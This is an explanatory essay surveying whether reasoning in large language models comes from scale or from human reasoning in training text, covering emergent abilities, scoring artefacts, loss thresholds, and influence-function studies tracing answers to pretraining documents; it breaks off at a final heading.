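# Is reasoning in language models a product of scale or of the human thought in their training data?

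## The two accounts and what each predicts

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write essays and computer code and solve problems in logic, mathematics and planning that people solve by reasoning. Researchers disagree about where this ability comes from. Some credit scale, arguing that reasoning arises once a model is large enough and learns from enough data. Others credit the human thought in the text that the models learn from, and some of these researchers deny that the models reason at all. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* canvassed researchers. None of them denied that the models can produce significant and accurate work, but they disagreed about what the models do to produce it.

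### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", after which the model should give a high probability to "dog". To write at length, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

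The network's predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. High-performing models have billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens. "Scale" refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes its cycle. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a formula measures how far the prediction was from the actual next token. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The paper's toy example is a model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and so continues "sleep" with "furiously". If it is then trained on all of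 Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", its prediction shifts towards something like "peacefully" without anyone writing a rule about sleeping into the network.

Even a base model, one that has been pretrained but not trained further, does more than pick the most common next word. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) gives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a capable model completes with 12. In ordinary text, the most likely token after "8 + 3 =" is almost certainly 11, but the examples in the prompt add one to each sum, and the model's prediction follows that pattern.

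Developers then train the base model further, usually in two stages, according to Kempt and Lavie's *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026). The model first learns from problems with detailed step-by-step solutions written by people. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries answers, successful ones receive a numerical reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from human raters, from a second network that imitates their preferences, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. The checking program is important to this dispute because it lets a model improve on a problem whose solution no person has supplied.

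A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic when the prompt contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write such steps without being asked. The steps help partly because the model can write down partial results and use them as input to later predictions. Kempt and Lavie cite a proof that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they answer at once.

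A sensible-looking chain of thought is weak evidence about how the model produced its answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the text need not match what goes on inside the model, and that one can often delete much of it without harm.

### Three questions, and three grades of reasoning

People who argue about these models often treat three questions as one: whether the models reason, what produced the ability they have, and whether the origin of an ability bears on what the ability is. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Someone can hold that a model got everything it has from human text and still count what it does as reasoning, or credit scale for every improvement since 2020 and still call the result very good retrieval. The usual mistake is to conclude that because a model learned from us, it must only be repeating us. That conclusion needs a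 further premise, which few people who draw it supply.

The answer to whether the models reason also depends on how much the word asks for, and three grades are worth keeping apart.

By the least demanding standard, a system reasons if it gives correct answers to problems that need several steps. Most tests use this standard. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers often judge reasoning by behaviour, for instance by whether a model sustains a coherent chain of inference or revises a conclusion when new evidence arrives. By this standard, today's models clearly reason at least some of the time.

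A correct answer may come from memory rather than reasoning. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who faced it may have had to think, but a candidate who answers it well today has probably studied a bank of interview questions. For language models, the equivalent problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain that contamination is hard to rule out because standard tests circulate widely online and software that searches for matching strings misses paraphrased questions. They add that failures call for caution too, since people make mistakes in tasks they have mastered, and a model's error doesn't always show that it lacks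 the ability.

In a more demanding grade of reasoning, a system computes intermediate conclusions internally and uses them to reach its answer. Asked whether a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes will arrive by 11:00, such a system works out an arrival time of 11:05, and its "no" depends on that value. Finding the value inside the network isn't enough to show this dependence. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. To show that a model uses an intermediate result, a researcher has to change that result inside the network and see whether the answer changes with it.

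Philosophers disagree about which processes count as inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, require sentence-like representations and built-in rules that govern the steps between them. Cameron Buckner's account is looser, since it allows inference to rest on judgements of similarity. His example is a population of lions that normally leave giraffes alone but have learned to attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed. A mechanism in a language model could therefore count as inference on Buckner's account but not on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's.

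Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models infer at all. They argue that if the models think, they do so only by association. Their test is whether reasons can change the transition from one mental state to another. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel ill at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the real cause was a poison on the fish. Only repeated harmless exposure, or pairing the fish with something pleasant, will break the link. They see pretraining as a case of repeated exposure and training on human ratings as a case of pairing with something pleasant. They admit that conversation is harder to explain this way, because a user can point out a mistake in a model's working and the model may then correct it, which looks a lot like responding to a reason. They deny that the model is responding to a reason, and much of their conclusion depends on that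 denial.

The most demanding grade of reasoning is drawing a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it. Boghossian (2018) defends this condition in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, and Smithies rejects it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. Someone whose mind merely drifts from "it rained" to "the streets are wet" does not meet it. Test scores and maps of a network's internals reveal little about whether a model meets it, so the evidence on language models bears mainly on correct answers and internal computation.

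### The three views

The scale account holds that reasoning arises because models and their training are large enough, whatever the text contains. Its best argument starts from the prediction task. A network can remove much of its error by learning which words tend to occur together. The remaining errors come where these associations aren't enough, like the last line of a proof or the total at the foot of an invoice. There are far too many such cases to memorise, but a computation that works out the answer would cover them all. Training tends to find one if the network is large enough and trains for long enough. This argument doesn't require the people who wrote the text to have been reasoning, so any data with deep enough regularities should work. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives one of the strongest versions of this view in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, arguing that neural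 networks have kept growing and kept beating the tests people set them, so to a considerable degree "we can regard 'intelligence' as solved".

Some measurements fit the scale account well. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) examined how often models worked out a task's hidden context and changed their rule after only a little feedback. Among open-weight models (those whose parameters the developer publishes), this ability followed an approximate power law in the number of parameters, so each doubling in size multiplied it by roughly the same factor. One explanation, offered in the paper as speculation, is that a larger network has more room to represent the context separately from the details of each example. Proprietary models generally did better than open-weight ones. That gap might be due to size, training data or later training, and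 the comparison cannot separate them.

On the human-text account, a model's reasoning comes from the human thought recorded in its training text, and scale only helps the model absorb it. A supporter might point to two things in the text. The first is written reasoning, such as proofs, worked solutions, forum arguments and commented code. From these a model could learn procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do a kind of task rather than of a particular answer. The second is language itself. Rothschild makes the boldest claim here, that only systems with extensive training in natural language reason well across many domains, and he explains this by compression. Thirty seconds of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A sentence drops nearly all the detail of a scene and keeps what people care about, which makes it feasible to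 predict what comes next. Video models with comparable computing power had trouble producing even a sensible continuation.

Rothschild wrote this in 2024, and when he lightly revised the chapter in May 2026, he judged that the newer reasoning models supported his view. His comparison isn't controlled, though, because systems without language have had different designs, goals and budgets. He denies that narrow goals explain their narrowness, but a cleaner experiment would keep the model the same size and change its training data.

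The reproduction view makes a stronger claim, that models do not reason and only recombine patterns found in human text. Many readers will know it from the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and colleagues coined in 2021. There isn't enough text in the world to hold a ready answer to everything people ask, as Rothschild points out, so the crude version of this view, that models copy out stored passages, is easy to refute. Kambhampati has a better version, which he calls "universal approximate retrieval". The model rebuilds a plausible completion word by word, combining pieces from a vast and inexact memory. The output can be new, but nothing in the process establishes that the conclusion follows.

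Kambhampati's evidence came from planning puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30 percent of them, and its score collapsed when his group gave the objects and actions unfamiliar names, a change that makes no difference to ordinary planning software. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Kambhampati has since softened his wording. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that what the models do lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He now explains the chain of thought in the same terms, as text that fills the model's context and makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as a person mutters half-relevant words to jog their memory.

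*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues on purely conceptual grounds that "reasoning" in a language model is only statistical inference. Its premise is that a language model is a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. This description is accurate, but it fits every language model equally well, whether the network looks an answer up or works it out. A chess program is likewise a function from positions to moves, and you can't tell from this whether it searches ahead. Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the "Re-description Fallacy", because restating what a network does as token prediction leaves open what mechanism produces the predictions.

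### Which views can be true together

The moderate versions of the scale account and the human-text account are compatible, because scale may be what lets a model learn what the text contains. A small network trained on every published proof may lack the capacity to learn the methods in them, while more scale may not help a network trained only on weather logs, since the logs may contain no methods of proof.

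One ability depends on both scale and training data. If a string of random tokens has B straight after A, and A appears again later, a model given the string predicts B. It cannot have memorised the string, because the string is random. But Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this less well when the tokens were rarer in their pretraining text, and better when the models were larger or pretrained for longer. From findings like these they develop a middle position, which they call "context-directed extrapolation", in which the model extends patterns from its training text and the prompt directs it to the relevant ones. Larger models do this more powerfully, which in their view explains why new abilities seem to emerge with size. They deny that this is advanced reasoning and expect it to have limits, though their evidence for the limits covers only models up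 to the generation of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model.

The history of chain-of-thought reasoning is just as mixed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the behaviour first appeared in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, when the prompt contained examples of step-by-step work, but it was brittle. Reinforcement learning later produced longer chains, with backtracking and self-correction, that did not depend on the wording of the prompt. The book attributes the behaviour to both scale and explicit training.

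The two accounts disagree in their strongest claims. If reasoning arises "whatever the text happens to contain", a model of the same size should still learn to reason from text with the human reasoning removed. If scale "only helps the model to absorb" what people wrote, further scaling should stop improving the model's reasoning once it has absorbed the reasoning in its training data.

The reproduction view implies that the models' apparent reasoning comes from human text, but reasoning can come from human text without being mere reproduction. A pupil who learns long division from a textbook still does the division, and can divide numbers that appear in no textbook. Rothschild traces the models' general reasoning to natural language and still insists that they draw inferences. Kempt and Lavie start from imitation and reach a similar conclusion. In their account, models imitate people thinking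 aloud, then test and revise the lines of reasoning they produce. They argue that a simulation that solves new problems this way is a form of reasoning. They consider it brittle because the models lack common sense and any grounding in the physical world.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) stays closer to the reproduction view. It holds that the process is purely statistical and that its output resembles reasoning because the statistical patterns contain human reasoning. Whether the model could still be reasoning depends on whether it learned a method it can apply to new material or only what a finished argument typically looks like. That is a factual question about the network, and knowing where the patterns came from does not answer it.

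### What each view predicts

The evidence people cite most often, that bigger models score better, fits all three views. A larger model may have learned to compute, may have absorbed more human method, or may be retrieving from a larger store, as Kambhampati suspected of GPT-4. Other tests distinguish between the views better. Researchers can estimate which training documents most influenced an answer, rename the objects in a familiar puzzle or change its rules, and trace the computation inside the network. They can also train a model on text from another era, or on no human text.

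Bumblebees have about a million neurons and don't learn from human text, yet they have solved a problem that was new to them. Antikythera's *Generality* argues that step-by-step thinking is probably not limited to big-brained animals, and cites Portia, a genus of jumping spider. A large brain's main advantage may be that it does many things quickly and in parallel. Evidence from animals can show that reasoning in general needs neither great size nor human text, but not that a language model could reason without them.

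The table gives the predictions of each view in its strong form.

| Test | Scale account | Human-text account | Reproduction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing the model | Ability keeps rising, and new abilities appear without new kinds of text | Ability rises until the model has absorbed what the text holds, then levels off | Scores rise on familiar kinds of problem and barely move on unfamiliar ones |
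| Tracing answers to documents | Influence spreads thinly over many documents, with no special role for written reasoning | Documents that demonstrate the method matter most, even when their numbers and topics differ | Documents that contain the answer, or something very close to it, matter most |
| Altering problems | Accuracy holds, and holds better in larger models | Accuracy holds where the text teaches the method and falls under rules that people seldom write about | Accuracy falls sharply once the wording departs from familiar versions |
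| Looking inside | Circuits compute intermediate results, sometimes by methods that no person uses | Circuits compute intermediate results, mostly by methods that people have described | Matching and lookup, with no intermediate results on which the answer depends |
| Training by reward | More training yields abilities that the base model lacked | Reward strengthens methods that the base model already had from text | Retrieval improves on the rewarded kinds of problem and does not carry over to others |
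| Replacing the text | Other data, if rich and plentiful enough, also produce reasoning | Reasoning weakens or disappears as human reasoning leaves the data | Without human text, even the appearance of reasoning disappears |
| Comparing with small brains | Very small brains solve few new problems, if reasoning in general needs size | Animals without language solve particular problems but do not reason across many domains | No prediction, since animals have no text to recombine |
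| Asking for results nobody has written down | Such results appear, and become more common as models grow | Such results appear where known methods combine in new ways, and rarely where a new method is necessary | Such results are lucky recombinations that only outside checking can pick out |

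## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Much of the scale account's appeal comes from reports that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. If a small network cannot add three-digit numbers but a larger one of the same design can, without extra training in arithmetic, then size seems to explain the difference. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected such cases from five families of models. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

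### The curves behind the claim

Each point on the graphs is a separate model. The horizontal axis shows the amount of computation used to train it, and the vertical axis shows its score on a task. In most cases the prompt contained a few solved examples and then a new question. An emergent ability appears as a line that stays near the level of random guessing and then climbs steeply.

On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. For sums with four or five digits, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters, its largest size. Similarly, chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, gave LaMDA no advantage over answering at once on mathematical word problems until the model had 68 billion parameters.

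Wei and colleagues did not think these thresholds were fixed. When researchers trained LaMDA to write down its working for eight-digit addition, the working began to help at only 40 million parameters. The jumps were also not concentrated in reasoning tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* includes an appendix that sorts the tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The share of tasks with sudden gains was not especially high in logical reasoning and was fairly low in mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, performance jumped most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. These results make it harder to treat a jump as the moment when a model begins to reason.

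### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and that a mistake in one digit makes a mistake in the next no more likely. An answer of *L* digits is then wholly right with probability *p* to the power *L*. For ten digits:

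| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The size of the test also matters. A model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it will probably get none right and seem to lack the ability.

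The formula explains much of the apparent jump in real figures. For three-digit addition, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. If the answers have three digits, those scores correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 percent of digits right. The last step spans almost four doublings in size, and the share of correct digits rose no faster per doubling than it did in the first step.

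Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by scoring the same outputs in two ways. As the models grew, accuracy on whole answers jumped, but the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer fell smoothly. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model got more whole answers right than guessing would give. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they produced an apparent jump themselves by changing the score. Networks that reconstruct images improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a cutoff.

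"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" claims that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have them. It also acknowledges that digits are not independent.

Partial-credit scores can rate a badly wrong answer as nearly right. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Wei and colleagues had also tried partial-credit scores on three tasks and still saw jumps. When they measured prediction error on six tasks, it was already falling on all six in models whose accuracy was no better than chance, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. On three of the six, however, the error began to fall faster at the same model size at which accuracy began to rise sharply.

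All-or-nothing scoring suits reasoning, though, because one bad step invalidates a ten-step proof. If models become steadily more reliable at single steps as they grow, they will go from nearly always failing at long arguments to often succeeding over a fairly narrow range of sizes. Users will notice a real change in what the models can do, even if nothing new has appeared inside the network.

### Loss, text and luck

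Size may also be the wrong quantity to plot. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters and saw 33 billion to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers compared each model's scores on twelve tests with its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Loss is the average of −log *q* over the training text, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

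Models with the same loss had the same scores, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more text. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly 11 percent, and then scores began to climb. If the amount of text stays fixed, loss falls as models grow, so a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size, which accounts for the curves of 2022. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern on an artificial memory task, where larger models needed fewer examples but nearly all sizes acquired the ability at about the same loss.

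Du and colleagues also answer the objection about scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by using the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. On a question with four options, a model that gives each 25 percent gets a Brier score of 0.75. Above the threshold, Du and colleagues' models improved on this measure but never beat 0.75. A model can improve that far just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without learning anything about the questions.

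Because every model learned from the same mixture of text, this experiment compares the effects of parameter count and quantity of text, but not the effect of what the text contains. Berti and colleagues describe two experiments from 2025 that changed the contents. Elhady and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a mostly English model with 7 billion parameters, on Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. One version was trained on only the new language, and another on a mixture that included 20 percent English. Both predicted the new language equally well, but their test scores differed by up to seven points because the version without English had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Averaging the model's parameters over the course of training, which kept them from changing too fast, also preserved this ability without the English text.

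Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share it learned them, and larger models needed a smaller share. They argue that a network's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces the loss most, so the network doesn't learn a rare kind of material until it is large enough or the material is common enough. The jump appears in the loss itself, so it can't be an effect of scoring, and it also occurred with simple reasoning tasks such as calculating the slope of a line. Of the results in this section, this one is the most useful for the wider dispute because it means that the size at which an ability appears depends partly on how much of the training text is relevant to that ability.

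Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected that many of these abilities were really a single one, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families on 22 tasks without such examples, and the models did little better than chance on all but two, one that drew on memory and one that tested grammar. Lu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning explains the apparent abilities and that training models to follow instructions doesn't produce genuine reasoning. Berti and colleagues object that newer models score far higher, for instance 96.4 percent on school mathematics for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But those models have had a great deal of further training, whose effects Lu and colleagues were trying to separate out, so the new scores limit the scope of the conclusion without refuting it. The conclusion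 also leaves in-context learning itself unexplained, and that ability too gets stronger as models grow.

Chance also affects where a jump appears. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of the same small network that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. On an addition task, the copies at many sizes split into a group that could handle longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. Most published curves use one copy at each size, so they can look smooth or sudden depending on which group each copy fell into. Berti and colleagues report that the chance of landing in the successful group rises smoothly with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the role of chance in Pythia, a family of pretrained language models. It also finds that altering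 a few attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on, can bring out an ability earlier than it would otherwise appear. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues in which further training enabled smaller models to use abilities they already had. A flat stretch of curve therefore doesn't prove that the smaller models completely lack the ability.

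The jumps mostly disappear when large numbers of models are compared. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None of the twelve tests showed the sharp transition seen in the 2022 graphs. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones. The models also differ in age, data and later training, any of which could hide the effect of size, so these results don't establish the ceiling that a supporter of the human-text account might see in them.

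### A stricter meaning of emergence

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out an odd consequence of the 2022 definition. If developers had only ever built large models, nobody could call any of their abilities emergent, because there would be no smaller models to compare them with, even though the large models themselves would be the same.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want a definition that refers to what happens inside the system. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following a single molecule. In physics and biology, they argue, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a short description of this kind is enough to predict what it does. The change need not be abrupt. They list five signs, at least some of which should be present:

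- a new internal organisation as the system grows
- a rapid transition to such an organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- abilities from one task that carry over to different ones

A jump in test scores is not enough, since a computer program may also do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop.

"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" sets a higher bar for claims of emergence in systems that learn than in water or crystals. In a crystal, complex properties arise from simple parts that follow simple rules. But training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually to fit text that is already full of structure. The more the text contains about the world and how people reason, the weaker the case for emergence, because the model may have learned that structure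 piece by piece. Someone who thinks reasoning in language models comes from human text therefore has a reason to be sceptical of emergence even where abilities really do jump as models grow.

On present evidence, language models in general don't meet this standard, though some of their abilities may. The best candidate that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is a small network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But this result didn't require enlarging the network. A later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak. Berti and colleagues accept the stricter standard and think that research on circuits has begun to meet it for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed haven't been tested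 against it.

### Size and text together

Larger models have usually trained on more text as well, so even a genuine jump in ability can be hard to attribute to size or data alone. The LaMDA model with 29 billion parameters trained on 132 billion tokens, while the next size up, at which arithmetic and the benefit of chain of thought appeared, trained on 292 billion. In DeepMind's Chinchilla family, the size that scored at chance on MMLU trained on about 200 billion tokens, and the size that scored above chance trained on 1.34 trillion. All sizes of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so its jump in arithmetic shows that more parameters can be enough when the amount of text stays the same.

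The content of the training text can matter as much as a model's size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages, may be one reason, but PaLM also differed in design, and no one has tested the differences one by one. They cite a better-controlled experiment on grammar, in which models of the same size and training computation learned a rule only once examples of it were frequent enough in the training text.

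Even so, GPT-3's curve could be explained by either scale or the human thought in its training data, as better scores from bigger models generally can. All the models on the 2022 graphs learned from human text, so comparing them can't show what increasing a model's size would do without that text.

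## Tracing a model's reasoning to its training documents

Another way to study where a model's reasoning comes from is to trace a particular answer to the training documents that affected it. If a model answers 21 to (7 − 4) × 7, the reproduction view predicts that the most influential documents contain that sum, while the human-text account predicts that they show how to do such sums. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For simple mathematics, they found that the influential documents often showed the method and seldom contained the answer.

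### Estimating the influence of one document

The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to train the model again without it and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function, a technique from statistics, estimates the result from the finished model. It gives the rate at which some output *f* would change if document *x* had counted slightly more in training:

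influence of *x* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *L*(*x*, θ) for its loss on the document. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇*L* measures how the loss on the document would change if each parameter moved a little, which determines the direction in which training on the document would push the parameters. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters move. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of *H* gives the shift in the parameters, which is small in directions where moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by ∇*f* converts this shift into a change in the output.

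Suppose a model has one parameter, its guess at a number, and trains on 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on each number is half the squared distance from the guess, training settles on the mean, 5. The curvature is 1, so the influence of the 9 on the guess is 9 − 5 = 4. Each number carries a third of the weight, so deleting the 9 should lower the guess by about 1.3, but the guess actually falls by 2, to 3. The estimate is off because the formula is exact only for tiny changes, and deleting one number in three is a large one. Deleting one document among millions is much closer to a tiny change.

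Ruis and colleagues used as the output the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. A score of 1 means the document multiplied this probability by about 2.7. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to compute, so they approximated it with EK-FAC.

### The questions and the documents

The two models, from Cohere's Command R series, had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers drew five million 512-token passages, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, from every stage of pretraining. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest and how tall it is, and 40 reasoning questions with an instruction to think step by step. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations like 5*x* + 21 = 91.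 The researchers chose tasks that the models got right at least 80 percent of the time.

For each question, the researchers ranked all five million passages by their influence on the model's whole written answer, including the intermediate steps. They then searched the top 500 passages for the answer. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases where one passage contained the first step and another contained the second.

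For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages for 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The most influential passage for the question about the tallest mountain was a list of trivia that included the question and its answer. By contrast, the same page of exercises on the order of operations was among the ten most influential passages for eleven of the twenty arithmetic questions.

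That page suggests that questions of one type share influential documents. To test this, the researchers correlated the scores of all five million passages for each pair of questions. Similar wording could also produce a correlation, so they added control questions that looked like the others but needed no reasoning. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope. For the smaller model, the scores for this control correlated with those for the slope questions at only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.32 among the slope questions.

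A stricter comparison counts only the pairs that correlated more strongly than any question in the group did with a question outside it.

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a line | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slope of a line | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Factual | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
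| Factual | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation among the equations. Layout also has some effect on factual questions. Two of them, about the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly's larva, correlated at 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and had the key word in quotation marks. The evidence for a shared method is therefore good for slopes, fair for arithmetic and poor for equations.

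The researchers also found passages that show how to calculate a slope, either with a formula or in code. These appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. It contained no numerical examples, so a model could have learned the procedure from it but not an answer.

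Code also mattered for the other tasks. Passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming, were 50 times as common among the top 50 passages for the smaller model's reasoning questions as in its training data, and 62 times as common for the larger model's. But code was also over-represented among the passages that most *lowered* the probability of the answers, and among the influential passages for the control questions. Code clearly affects how these models write out a solution, for better and worse, though some of the effect may come from its format.

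### Why both sides can cite the results

The results do not fit well with the reproduction view, at least for these tasks. If the models were assembling remembered answers, passages containing those answers should have ranked high, as they often did for the factual questions. The human-text account fits the results better, since the high-ranking passages included formulas, exercises and code that people had written to show how to solve this kind of problem.

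A supporter of the scale account can accept all of this and point out that the models applied the method to new numbers. For the amount of information in the answer, single passages also usually influenced reasoning less than factual recall, and the difference was greater in the larger model. That looks like a general ability built from many sources. However, the larger model's influence scores were somewhat more concentrated in the top-ranked documents for reasoning than for facts, which is the opposite of what one might expect if the ability came from small contributions from across the whole corpus. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to remember it, while a smaller set of documents may be enough to teach a method.

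The experiment can't show that the method had to come from a person, because it ranked the passages the models had trained on without comparing them to a corpus of the same procedures with no human authors. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on computer-generated procedures improves their later learning of language, code and mathematics, so human authorship may not be what makes such documents useful.

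### Common numbers and rare ones

An earlier result fits the reproduction view better. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared how often numbers occur in the Pile, a public collection of training text, with the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on it. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points.

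With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the tenth that appeared most often in the training data than when it was among the tenth that appeared least often. For addition, where it got 88 percent right, the gap was 17 points. When Razeghi and colleagues instead counted how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer, the gap in multiplication grew to 90 points, as one would expect if the model remembered particular products.

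The study makes no causal claim, and the numbers people write most often, like 10 and 20, may also be the easiest to multiply. With eight examples, GPT-J was almost perfect at converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, and showed no gap between common and rare numbers on that task.

These findings conflict less with those of Ruis and colleagues than they may seem to. GPT-J had to give the product immediately, while the Command R models wrote out their steps and worked with easier arithmetic. A general method can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Ruis and colleagues accept that reasoning can depend on frequencies in the training data, and that a model may retrieve an answer it has seen often enough.

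### Why it helps to go through a neighbouring fact

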